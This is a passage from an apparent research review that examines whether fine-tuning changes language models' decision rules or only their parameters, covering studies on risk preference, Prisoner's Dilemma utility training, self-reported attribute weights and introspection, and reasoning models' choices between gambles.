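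According to the paper's text, both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals of the estimates. But the printed standard errors, 0.000003 and 0.000017, give intervals of about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.00453 to 0.00459, and neither contains its target. The gaps between the estimates and their targets hardly affect behaviour, however. In the example above, the larger gap changes the difference in value by only 0.05 points.

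### Most of the visible change needs the higher sensitivity

The scale κ rose by a factor of 26 in the nearly risk-neutral model and by a factor of 19 in the other. For the same two portfolios, the fitted formula shows what each parameter contributes:

| | κ | β | Riskier portfolio chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 48% |
| Only β changed | 0.039 | 0.000087 | 56% |
| Only κ changed | 1.001 | 0.0091 | 9% |
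| Both changed | 1.001 | 0.000087 | 99.7% |

The fall in β reverses the model's preference, but with the sensitivity κ unchanged, it would have raised the share of risky choices by only eight percentage points. Before fine-tuning, Llama had the lowest κ of the twelve models in the study, so it was close to indifferent on most pairs. Its new κ is not extreme, since Gemma 4 31B had a κ of 1.48 without any such training.

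The model trained toward 0.0045 reacts more strongly to risk than before, even though its β halved. The coefficient on risk, κβ, grew about ninefold, so a given increase in risk now shifts the model's log-odds about nine times as far. β fell because it is the ratio of this coefficient to the coefficient on expected return, which grew about nineteenfold. Reporting only β would make the model seem less sensitive to risk than it was before training.

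Buchanan and Foster chose the higher κ. They trained three otherwise identical models toward β* = 0.0001 with κ set to 1, 2 and 4, and recovered values of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. They kept the model trained with κ = 1 because its choices changed least when they added a third portfolio.

### Choosing by expected value, or by one number

The quadratic formula reduces to expected value when β = 0. If that formula describes Llama both before and after training, then training moved the model from clear risk aversion to nearly expected-value choice by changing only the parameters of its decision rule.

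But the prompt states each portfolio's expected return, so a model can maximise expected value without multiplying payoffs by probabilities. It can just compare the two stated returns and ignore the standard deviations. This is a heuristic by the definition used so far, and its predictions are almost the same as those of the formula with β = 0.000087. The two differ most when the returns are equal, but even then, with standard deviations of 10% and 55%, the formula gives the safer portfolio only a 56% probability of being chosen.

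Describing the same investments as lists of payoffs and probabilities, without stating their returns, would help show whether a model had learned to maximise expected value or to compare the stated returns. Only a model that had learned to maximise expected value could still apply its rule, because the other rule needs stated returns.

### Why a good fit after training is weak evidence

Fine-tuning trains the network to match the quadratic formula, so a high R² afterward shows that the training worked. The R² would be just as high if the model had followed a different rule beforehand. Whether fine-tuning changed the structure of the decision rule therefore depends on how well the quadratic formula described the model before fine-tuning, compared with rival formulas.

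The R² of 0.886 before training overstates how well the formula fits in general, because Buchanan and Foster selected those pairs to make the two coefficients easy to estimate, which favours large differences in return and risk. On randomly drawn pairs, the R² was 0.71, leaving 29% of the variation in the logit gaps unexplained. Buchanan and Foster did not fit any alternative formula, such as one that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation or divides return by risk, though they could do so with the logits they already have.

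The untrained model's β is also unstable. It was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.00015 with a more compact prompt presenting the same portfolios, and 0.0058 with a third wording. When the model reasoned in text before choosing, β was 0.0050. Rewording the question can bring the untrained model almost as close to risk neutrality as fine-tuning did. The published estimates for the other wordings cover only untrained models, so they don't show whether the trained model's β would stay near 0.000087 with a new prompt.

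Testing on new pairs is a weak test here because all the test portfolios fall within the range of the training portfolios, which had expected returns from 2% to 26% and standard deviations from 10% to 80%. A network that had learned a smooth approximation to the formula within this range would pass, even if it didn't follow the formula outside it.

### Changes in the consistency tests

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices behave as a stable set of preferences should. A score of 1 is perfect.

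| Requirement | Before | β* = 0.0001 | β* = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness: all probability falls on the offered labels | 0.902 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Reflexivity: identical portfolios are equally likely | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Continuity: gradual changes pass through indifference | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity: higher return with lower risk wins | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity: choices do not form cycles | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
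| Independence: a worse third option leaves the odds alone | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

The training targeted most of these properties directly. The full loss has extra terms that penalise probability on non-label tokens, unequal treatment of identical portfolios, preference cycles, and odds that shift when a third portfolio is added to the menu. Another term trains the slopes of the logit gap with respect to return and risk. The gains in completeness and reflexivity are therefore further signs that the optimisation succeeded.

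Buchanan and Foster also trained a model toward β* = 0.0001 with an earlier version of the loss that lacked most of these terms. This model fitted the quadratic formula with an R² of 0.9997, better than its successor, but scored only 0.355 on independence and 0.606 on reflexivity. So a language model can match a utility function almost perfectly on pairs of portfolios and still depart from it when the menu includes a third portfolio that is worse than both others.

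Irrelevant options appear to distort the 0.0045 model's valuations far less after training, even though its independence score fell from 0.920 to 0.800. The score measures how far the third option moves the log-odds, and a higher κ enlarges every movement. If all comparisons had shifted by the same amount, the score before training would correspond to a shift in value worth about 4.2 percentage points of expected return, and the score after training to about 0.6 points.

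The decline in transitivity is harder to dismiss. The 0.0045 model's choices formed a cycle in five of 120 testable sets of three portfolios, so the model has not learned the formula exactly.

### A self-interested and a moral player

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) put their formulas into the training examples instead of the loss. They used supervised fine-tuning to make two Prisoner's Dilemma players from GPT-4o, one self-interested and one moral.

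In this version of the game, the first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees that move before choosing. If both cooperate, each earns R, and if both defect, each earns P. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S, where T > R > P > S. The model may play either role, so it gives three decisions in advance: its first move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection. It also estimates how often other players will cooperate in each position.

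If x is the model's strategy and ŷ its beliefs about the other player, the self-interested player maximises its expected payoff:

U = E[own payoff | x, ŷ]

The moral player also considers what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy:

U = (1 − m) · E[own payoff | x, ŷ] + m · E[own payoff | x, x]

The second term is a version of Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Lu and colleagues set the moral weight m to 0.5. (They call it κ, but it is unrelated to Buchanan and Foster's scale.)

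Each player's training set had 400 games with different payoffs. Every example contained the calculation as well as the answer. The calculations used beliefs that match how human players behave, with 33% cooperating when they move first, 28% repaying cooperation and 11% cooperating after a defection. In one example, T is 90, R is 81, P is 38 and S is 34. For the self-interested player moving first, cooperating is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 and defecting is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72, so it should cooperate. When it moves second, it should always defect.

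### The estimates before and after

To describe the results, Lu and colleagues fitted a more general utility function. It includes the moral term and subtracts two penalties, which are proportional to how far the other player is ahead (envy) and how far the model itself is ahead (guilt). The probability of choosing a strategy with utility U is proportional to e^(U/λ), so λ measures noise, the inverse of choice sensitivity. They estimated the parameters from pooled choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games.

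| | GPT-4o before | Self-interested: target | After | Moral: target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 0.035 | 0 | −0.030 | 0 | −0.008 |
| Guilt | 0.610 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.443 |
| Moral weight m | 0.054 | 0 | 0.172 | 0.5 | 0.406 |
| Noise λ | 1.77 | – | 4.53 | – | 2.41 |

The moral player's m rose most of the way to its target, but its guilt weight stayed far above zero. The self-interested player's guilt weight fell as intended, but its m moved in the wrong direction. Buchanan and Foster's loss fixed the form of the logit gaps directly, so their estimates could hardly have missed by this much. Here the training fixed only the text of the examples, which makes the fitted parameters a more demanding test of what the model learned.

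In six test games with 50 sessions each, the model fine-tuned to be self-interested always cooperated as first mover and always defected as second mover. Given the beliefs in its training examples, a self-interested player should have defected as first mover in five of the six games, and given the beliefs the model itself stated, in all six. Lu and colleagues suggest that this mismatch comes from their selection of training examples, because cooperating first was the best move in many of them.

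The test instructions may have contributed, because they limited answers to 20 characters, whereas the training examples had taught the model to write out its calculation. Without room to calculate, the model may have given the most common answer in its training data. Letting it write out its reasoning on the same six games would test this.

A rule that ignores the payoffs, "cooperate first, otherwise defect", predicts all of this model's Prisoner's Dilemma choices and may also explain the rise in m. When T is 90, S is 10 and P is 15, two players who both follow the rule earn T in one role and S in the other, an average of 50, while two players who always defect earn only 15. The moral term therefore gives the rule a high value, so the estimate of m can rise even if the model does no moral reasoning.

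Fine-tuning still had a large effect that prompting did not have. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be self-interested without fine-tuning it, the model kept reciprocating cooperation in almost every session.

### A new parameter value or a new structure

In a draft from January 2026, Lu and colleagues describe both players as maximising "restricted versions" of the general utility function. On that view, the moral player differs from the self-interested one only in the value of m. Treating a nested family as a single candidate, as recommended earlier for prospect theory, gives the same label. The estimate of m for GPT-4o before fine-tuning was also not exactly zero.

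One could reasonably object that raising m from zero is a structural change, because it adds a quantity that a self-interested player never needs, the payoff against an imaginary copy of itself. A change in risk aversion only reweights quantities that the decision maker already uses. As with tallying and take-the-best, the label depends on whether one lists the self-interested player and the player with positive m as separate candidates, not on the data.

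How one classifies m matters less than whether the utility function describes GPT-4o's choices before fine-tuning, which data can settle. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated in 97% of cases when it moved first, repaid cooperation in 98% and cooperated after a defection in 2%, and its choices changed little with the payoffs. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may have followed a fixed rule, "cooperate when possible". They describe their parameters as "pseudo-true values", the values that make an imperfect model fit as well as it can. If a fixed rule predicts the choices before fine-tuning better than any setting of the utility function, and the utility function predicts better afterwards, the change is structural however one classifies m.

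In the Prisoner's Dilemma, fine-tuning the self-interested player seems to have replaced one fixed answer with another. The evidence for a utility function is stronger for the moral player, but much of it comes from one of the six games. In that game T is 90, R is 45, P is 15 and S is 10. Mutual cooperation earns each player 45, less than the average of 50 when one exploits the other and chance decides the roles. Under the moral formula and the beliefs used in training, the best choices are to defect when moving first, defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. In a version of the experiment without cues about the player's identity, the trained model gave this odd answer in every session.

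With identity cues, the moral model's answers to that game were mixed. In the other five games, it almost always cooperated first, reciprocated cooperation and punished defection, as GPT-4o had before training. A proper comparison would need many more games in which mutual cooperation yields less than the average of T and S, because the old habit and the new formula clearly predict different choices only in those games.

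### Transfer to other games

A utility function, unlike a memorised answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, makes predictions for games the model never saw in training, without any new parameters. Transfer to those games is therefore useful evidence that the model learned the function rather than the answer, provided one first works out what the function predicts. Lu and colleagues began with two games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

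In the trust game, the first player either invests or declines, which leaves both players with P. If the first player invests, the second player either shares the proceeds, so that each gets R, or keeps them and gets T while the first player gets S. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal split of 50 each or an unequal one. If the second player rejects an unequal split, both get 10.

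| Decision | GPT-4o | Self-interested | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: invests | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: shares the proceeds | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: proposes an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% |

A self-interested second player in the trust game should never share, whatever it believes. The trained model shared less often than before training, but it still shared in 55% of sessions. It also shared more often when T was 90 than when T was 80, even though the higher T made keeping the proceeds more profitable. Without identity cues, it shared in only 9% of sessions, much closer to the predicted zero.

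The results from the ultimatum game contradict the utility function more sharply. An unequal split always gave the second player at least 15, so a self-interested player should accept it rather than reject it and get 10. Yet acceptance fell from 92% to 56% after training toward self-interest, and the trained model rejected every offer of 15. Lu and colleagues say the theory predicts that a moral player will also accept every offer, but the model trained to be moral rejected about half of them.

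The moral player did better in the trust game. When R is 50, sharing earns no more on average than exploitation would if everyone exploited, so self-interest makes keeping the proceeds the better choice. In the version without identity cues, the model shared in 0% and 16% of sessions in the two games where R was 50, and in every session where R was 60 or 70. This is the study's best evidence that training taught a relation between payoffs and choices, but a shortcut that compares the total payoffs from cooperation and exploitation would produce much the same pattern.

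### Self-driving cars and prices

Lu and colleagues next asked about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. All three models always judged it moral to save more lives, but they differed when asked how likely they would be to buy a car programmed to do so, on a scale from 0 to 100. The self-interested model averaged 87.5 when the fellow passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The moral model averaged 67 and 66, and the untrained GPT-4o averaged 71 and 66.

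Lu and colleagues consider the self-interested model's answers consistent with self-interest when the personal stakes change. But its utility function contains only its own payoff, and it was asked to imagine itself in the car whether its companion was a coworker or a family member. Self-interest would favour a car that protects its passengers in both cases. The model's average willingness to buy such a car was 1.35 with a coworker and zero with a family member. This difference must come from what GPT-4o already associated with those words, or with being "rational", not from the utility function.

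In the last application, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, in three separate runs per prompt. Firms that each maximise their own profit in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. One prompt emphasised long-run profit and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The average prices in the last 20 rounds were:

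| | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The self-interested model's prices are plausible for its utility function. It charged almost exactly the competitive price under one prompt, and even selfish firms can sustain higher prices in a repeated game. The moral model charged less than the self-interested one under both prompts, which Lu and colleagues regard as consistent with Kantian preferences. But their formula makes moral firms charge more than selfish ones. Its moral term ignores customers and counts only the profit a firm would earn if its rival charged the same price, which is highest at the monopoly price. With m at 0.5, two such firms would settle at about 1.71 in a single round.

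A general inclination toward fairness would explain the moral model's low prices, equal splits and rejection of unequal offers better than the utility function used to generate its training data. Researchers could test this by presenting the pricing game as an abstract choice of numbers, with the same payoffs but no customers. The utility function predicts the same choices in both versions, whereas concern for customers would not affect choices in the abstract one.

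## Teaching GPT-4o new weights for the attributes of options

Lu and colleagues wrote the calculation they wanted GPT-4o to learn into every training example. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini only on choices generated by weighted adding. They then estimated each model's weights from new choices and asked the model to state its weights. The weights clearly changed. Whether the models add up weighted attributes at all is harder to tell, and a model's own report helps settle this less than one might hope.

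### One hundred fictional buyers

The researchers invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each agent's options differ on five fixed attributes, which for condos include floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and no model could guess his weights from common sense.

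The training data contained 50 choices for each agent, 5,000 in all, but not the weights. The researchers put all the attributes on a common scale before weighting and adding them.

After fine-tuning, each model made 50 new choices for every agent, in separate prompts and at a temperature of 0. Plunkett and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each agent's choices:

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄ + b₅d₅

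Each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, divided by that attribute's range, and each b is an estimated weight. The constant b₀ accounts for any preference for one of the labels. Apart from b₀, the formula is weighted adding combined with the choice function from the first section. The estimated weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

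If the original models already used weighted adding, fine-tuning changed only the parameters of their rule. But Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models only to report weights for these agents, so there are no choices from before fine-tuning to compare with those made after it.

### What a correlation of 0.84 leaves open

The model's decision rule after fine-tuning is also uncertain, because the regression assumes weighted adding and returns five weights whatever rule the model follows. If a model looked only at the heaviest attribute, the regression would give that attribute a large weight and the others weights near zero. These estimates would still correlate with the targets.

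Because the target weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, one can calculate how large the correlation would be for several rules:

| Rule | Correlation with the target weights |
|---|---|
| Add all five attributes with the correct weights | 1.00 |
| Add all five with equal weights and the correct signs | 0.87 |
| Add only the two heaviest, with the correct weights | 0.85 |
| Use only the heaviest | 0.65 |

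These four figures assume perfect measurement, and the noise in estimates from 50 choices would lower all of them. Error-free choices also don't determine the overall size of an agent's weights, because doubling all five weights doesn't change any choice. Even an agent that added its weighted attributes exactly would therefore score below 1.

The observed correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 are too high for a model that used only the most heavily weighted attribute for every agent, but they are close to those of the two other shortcuts. One of these requires a model to learn only whether each attribute counts for or against an option. Simulating 50 choices per agent from each rule and running the same regression would show whether the shortcuts can produce correlations this high.

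A correlation between two sets of weights also doesn't measure how well the regression fits the choices, and Plunkett and colleagues don't report how many new choices the regression predicts. Even a high number would be weak evidence about which rule the model uses if the options were drawn at random, because exact weighted adding and equal weighting choose the same option in roughly 85% of random pairs.

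### A pair of condos that separates the rules

Suppose Macbeth has the weights below. The values for condos A and B run from 0 to 1, and the last column is the weight times the difference between the two values.

| Attribute | Weight | A | B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 90 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −45 |
| Ceiling height | 80 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +32 |
| Walkability | 60 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +48 |
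| Monthly fee | −40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Natural light | 10 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −9 |

Of these rules, only weighted adding with the full set of weights selects A, by 108 to 82. Take-the-best stops at floor area and selects B. Tallying has to guess, since each condo is ahead on two attributes. Both of the shortcuts that came close to the observed correlations select B. Equal weights give B 1.5 against 1.3 for A, and the two heaviest attributes alone give it 87 against 74.

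A researcher could construct a few hundred pairs like this one across the agents and keep them out of the fitting. On these pairs, a weighted adder should nearly always take the option in A's position, a take-the-best chooser almost never, and a tallying model half the time. A result of 50% would be ambiguous, because a model that switched between weighted adding and take-the-best could also produce it. A tiny change in the monthly fee would distinguish the two. If A's fee is 0.49 and B's is 0.51, tallying favours A by three attributes to two, and if the fees are swapped, it favours B. The weighted totals move by less than one point, and only a tallying model would change its choice.

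The pairs should be based on the weights estimated from each agent's ordinary choices, not on the target weights. Otherwise, a model that adds up the attributes with slightly wrong weights might pick B and look as if it were using take-the-best. The rival decision rules also need to be fitted. This is easy for take-the-best because the attributes vary continuously and almost never tie, so the researcher only has to find which attribute comes first and in which direction it counts, which leaves ten possibilities per agent. Fitting each agent separately would also show whether the model adds when choosing for Macbeth but takes a shortcut when choosing for Thor.

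A rougher check, which needs no new choices, is to compare the Gini coefficients of the estimated and target weights. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* uses this coefficient to measure how unequal a set of attribute weights is. For five attributes, it is 0 if all the weights are equally large and 0.8 if one attribute has all the weight. Macbeth's weights above have a coefficient of 0.29. If the estimates for GPT-4o had similar coefficients for every agent, however unequal the targets were, the model probably learned little more than the signs. Noise in the estimates makes equal weights look unequal, so the comparison again needs simulated data.

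### Rival rules for choices without fine-tuning

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared weighted adding with rival decision rules on held-out choices, but didn't fine-tune any model. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" setting. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on each of four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Every choice involved a trade-off, because each option was better than the other on at least one attribute.

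For each theme and model setting, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems and used it to predict the choices on another 100. They compared it with two rules that have no parameters to fit, one that adds up the differences with equal weights and one that tallies. The table gives the share of the models' choices that the regression and each rule predicted correctly.

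| Theme | Fitted weights | Equal weights | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.779 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Policy | 0.832 | 0.686 | 0.638 |
| Software | 0.800 | 0.687 | 0.639 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to tallying and equal weighting, because both predict A whenever the options tie. If the attribute levels are spread evenly, the options tie on the count used by tallying in 36% of problems and on the unweighted sum used by equal weighting in 25%. Every pair appears with the labels both ways round, so predicting A for ties will match a consistent model half the time. Without the ties, tallying correctly predicts about 71% of choices and equal weighting about 76%. The fitted regression still does better, averaging 80% with the ties included.

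It may not be possible to do much better than 80%. Freedman and Toni collected twelve answers to each test problem, three from each of four versions of the prompt. Two answers to the same problem favoured the same option only 73% of the time. A rule that uses only the attribute levels must make the same prediction for all twelve, so it can be right at most about 84% of the time.

Freedman and Toni also fitted two more flexible models. The first gives every attribute separate coefficients for a one-step difference (medium against low) and a two-step difference (high against low). Several rules are special cases of this model. It is weighted adding if each two-step coefficient is double the one-step coefficient, and tallying if all the coefficients are equal. With one-step coefficients of 27, 9, 3 and 1, doubled for two steps, it makes the same choices as take-the-best, because two-step advantages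 on all three lesser attributes add up to 26, which is less than one step on the first. On held-out data, it fit slightly better than the plain regression (a negative log-likelihood of 1.195 against 1.207 per prompt) but predicted practically the same share of choices.

The second flexible model is a lookup table with one entry for each combination of four differences. In principle, it can reproduce any rule based on those differences, including rules in which one attribute's importance depends on another. It predicted 80.6% of choices, against 80.4% for the plain regression. This is only mild evidence against strong interactions, because there are 464 possible combinations and only 400 training problems. For many combinations, the table has little data and falls back on the first flexible model's predictions.

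Freedman and Toni left take-the-best out of their comparison, but some of their estimates are relevant to it. With coefficients of 27, 9, 3 and 1, the first attribute would have 68% of the total weight. The heaviest attribute had 40% for Qwen3-14B in the policy theme (effectiveness) and 38% for Ministral-3-14B in the software theme (reliability). Neither model seems to have followed take-the-best with a fixed order of attributes, though a model that changed the order from problem to problem could produce such weights.

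### Taking one attribute away

Fitted weights describe a pattern in past choices, so Freedman and Toni tested whether the attributes with large weights actually influence the choice. They removed one attribute from the description, or set it to medium for both options, and asked the model again. They first tested GPT-5-mini without thinking in the drugs theme, where efficacy had the largest weight, followed by safety, durability and adherence. Removing attributes with larger weights changed more choices. In two other cases, setting the attribute with the largest weight to medium changed 46% of Qwen3-14B's policy choices and 38% of Ministral-3-14B's software choices.

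The test also applies to take-the-best, which predicts that neutralising the last attribute in the order should never change the choice. At least two attributes differ in every problem, so the rule always decides before it reaches the last one. In Qwen3-14B's policy choices, the attribute with the smallest weight, ease of implementation, accounted for 16% of the total effect. Some of this must be sampling noise, because the models often contradict themselves on identical problems. Asking the unchanged question twice and subtracting the changes that occur anyway would give a better estimate.

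The same test would be easy to run on the fine-tuned GPT-4o. If the model uses only the two heaviest attributes for each agent, neutralising the other three will make no difference beyond noise. If it adds up all five, the effect of neutralising each one should roughly follow its estimated weight.

### Asking the model for its weights

Plunkett and colleagues showed the models a pair of options and asked them to state how heavily they weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, rather than choose between the options. The researchers averaged ten reports per agent. Each report had its own prompt, so the models couldn't infer their weights from their earlier choices.

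| Correlation of reported with estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the original models' reports with the weights that the fine-tuned models used, and confirms that common sense helped little. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights of 50 agents and tested them on the other 50. This training also helped with 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had never specified. For these agents, the models had to rely on their own ideas of, for example, what Jean Valjean wants from a breakfast cereal. The correlation for the new agents rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

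These reports are surprisingly good, but a correct report of weights does not show that the model adds the weights up. A fine-tuned model could store and report all five of Macbeth's weights but compare condos on floor area alone. The regression would then find one large weight. If the model behaved this way for every agent, its perfectly accurate reports would still correlate with the estimated weights at about 0.65. If it used the two heaviest attributes, the correlation would be about 0.85. The reported values of 0.74 and 0.75 lie between these.

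The question demands five numbers, so a model that tallies cannot say that it counts advantages, although it might give all five attributes the same number. In a study of people, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) allowed for diverse strategies when they modelled participants' choices, then compared the results with what participants said about their own process. Many participants were highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. One could ask a language model which of several rules it used, and check the answer against its choices between pairs like the two condos above.

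Plunkett and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on choices may have made the models' reports accurate as a side effect, without the models examining anything when they answer. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing, where an intervention changes a model's internal state and also makes its report accurate, but the report doesn't depend on the state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the prompt. But they hold that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own decision process, which accurate reports alone cannot establish.

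A follow-up with openly available models found that a model can learn to choose by new weights without reporting them accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on choices by 100 characters and tracked the models' choices and reports during training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the weights estimated from its choices already correlated with the target weights at 0.82 after 1,000 steps, but its reports correlated with the estimated weights at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was not trained on reports. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up choosing well, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices.

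Atkinson and colleagues then looked inside the network for a common cause of the choices and the reports. On top of each of the two checkpoints, they trained small sets of additional weights (adapters) for single new characters, and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choice and to the report. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. Accurate reports therefore seem to draw partly on the same stored preferences as the choices. This is useful evidence against bypassing, but it concerns where the preferences are stored, not how the model combines them to choose. A tallying model could also use the same stored signs for its choices and its reports.

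Atkinson and colleagues compared only adapters whose estimated weights correlated with the targets at 0.9 or more, which they take to ensure that the decision process is close to linear. The threshold doesn't exclude tallying. If a model just counted advantages for a character with weights of 100, 80, 60, −70 and −90, its estimated weights would have the correct signs and be about equal in size. Apart from estimation error, they would correlate with the targets at 0.98.

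### The attribute that mattered most

Freedman and Toni asked their models to name only the most important attribute along with each choice, instead of giving five numbers. The named attribute matched the one that contributed most to the regression's predicted choice in 61% of cases (57% for drugs, 70% for policy and 56% for software). A second method, which asked the model in a fresh prompt to score how decisive each attribute was, also agreed with the regression in 61% of cases.

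Part of the disagreement comes from asking for a single deciding attribute. When a model adds up four contributions, no single attribute decides the choice, and the largest contribution may be barely larger than the next. Freedman and Toni compared the attribute each model named with the one that, according to the regression, contributed most to the option the model chose. These attributes differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11% of the time where they were furthest apart. One would expect this pattern from weighted adding with imprecise reports. Under take-the-best, exactly one attribute always decides the choice, and a model with good access to its own rule should be able to name it.

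When the regression and the model identified different attributes, the regression was the better guide to the choice. Across 314 such cases, removing the attribute identified by the regression changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute named by the model. This gives some reason to trust the weights estimated from a fine-tuned model's choices over its report when they conflict, and removing attributes can test this case by case.

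### When choices shift but the weights do not

So far this report has treated the weights as fixed for a given model and agent. In people, they also depend on context. According to a theory by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, someone shopping for jam in an organic farm store thinks of it as a treat and focuses more on quality, whereas in a convenience store the same person thinks of it as a staple and focuses more on price. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way. Twelve models chose between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products, after cues that presented the purchase either as a pleasure or as a practical matter.

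The choices shifted as they do in people. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the cue suggested pleasure. The obvious explanation is a change in the weights for price and quality, and a researcher who fitted only that formula would find one. Sun and colleagues instead measured the weights separately, by varying the price while holding quality constant and vice versa. They used this regression, here without its control terms:

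ln[P(premium)/P(standard)] = β₁H + β₂ ln r + β₃H ln r

H is 1 for a pleasure cue and 0 for a practical one, and r is the factor by which they raised the premium price or, in a separate regression, the ratio of the two quality scores. β₁ is a general shift towards the premium version, and β₃ is the change in sensitivity to price or quality. If pleasure cues reweight the attributes as they do in people, β₃ should be positive in both regressions, weakening the negative effect of price and strengthening the positive effect of quality.

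Ten of the models provided the probabilities needed for this test. Both changes matched the human pattern in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. Both went the opposite way in 12%, and only one matched in the remaining 62%. The models still responded systematically to price and quality. Doubling the price ratio reduced premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44.

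The cues moved the log-odds most when the model had been undecided without a cue, and less when it had a clear preference, so a constant change in log-odds doesn't fully explain the shift either. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models first classify the purchase, as people do, and that cues matter most when the classification is unclear. They acknowledge that other theories could make the same predictions, and they took the human pattern from earlier research rather than giving people the same questions.

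Fine-tuning could change choices in the same misleading way. A model trained on an agent who often buys the more expensive condo might come to prefer premium options in general, while its sensitivity to price stays the same. Varying one attribute at a time, before and after fine-tuning, would distinguish this preference from a new price weight. It would also help to repeat the measurement with a sentence of context in the prompt, such as that the condo is a reward for a promotion. Plunkett and colleagues estimated Macbeth's weights with a single wording that gave no context, and a model that has learned those weights may not apply them when context is added.

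## Training for mathematical reasoning and choices close to expected value

Many developers release a "thinking" version of a language model alongside one for ordinary chat, and the thinking version often chooses between gambles almost exactly as expected value prescribes. Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik document this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which compares 20 language models and 360 people. They suggest that training for mathematical reasoning causes the difference between the two versions. The versions clearly choose differently, but it is much harder to tell from the data whether training replaced one decision rule with another, partly because the choices barely constrain the parameters of the paper's formula.

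### Three pairs of gambles

All the questions come from three pairs.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 against 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 against 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 against 0.80 |

Each pair also appears with losses in place of gains, which reverses the ranking by expected value. Ge and colleagues presented the options in both orders. They asked for the letter alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation, and collected ten answers to each prompt.

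In a second format, the prompt listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option instead of stating probabilities. The researchers drew eight such histories for each of the six questions, so this format has 48 questions.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues measured how similar two models are by correlating the models' choice proportions across all the prompts. They used the same method to compare models with an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value.

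The seven commercial or frontier models fell into two groups. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) correlated with the expected-value chooser at 0.86 to 1, while the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) stayed below 0.5. Correlations were above 0.8 within a group and typically 0.6 or lower between groups. People's choices barely correlated with expected value (0.14), probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it. The conversational models did not choose like people either. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose choices correlated with people's at 0.42.

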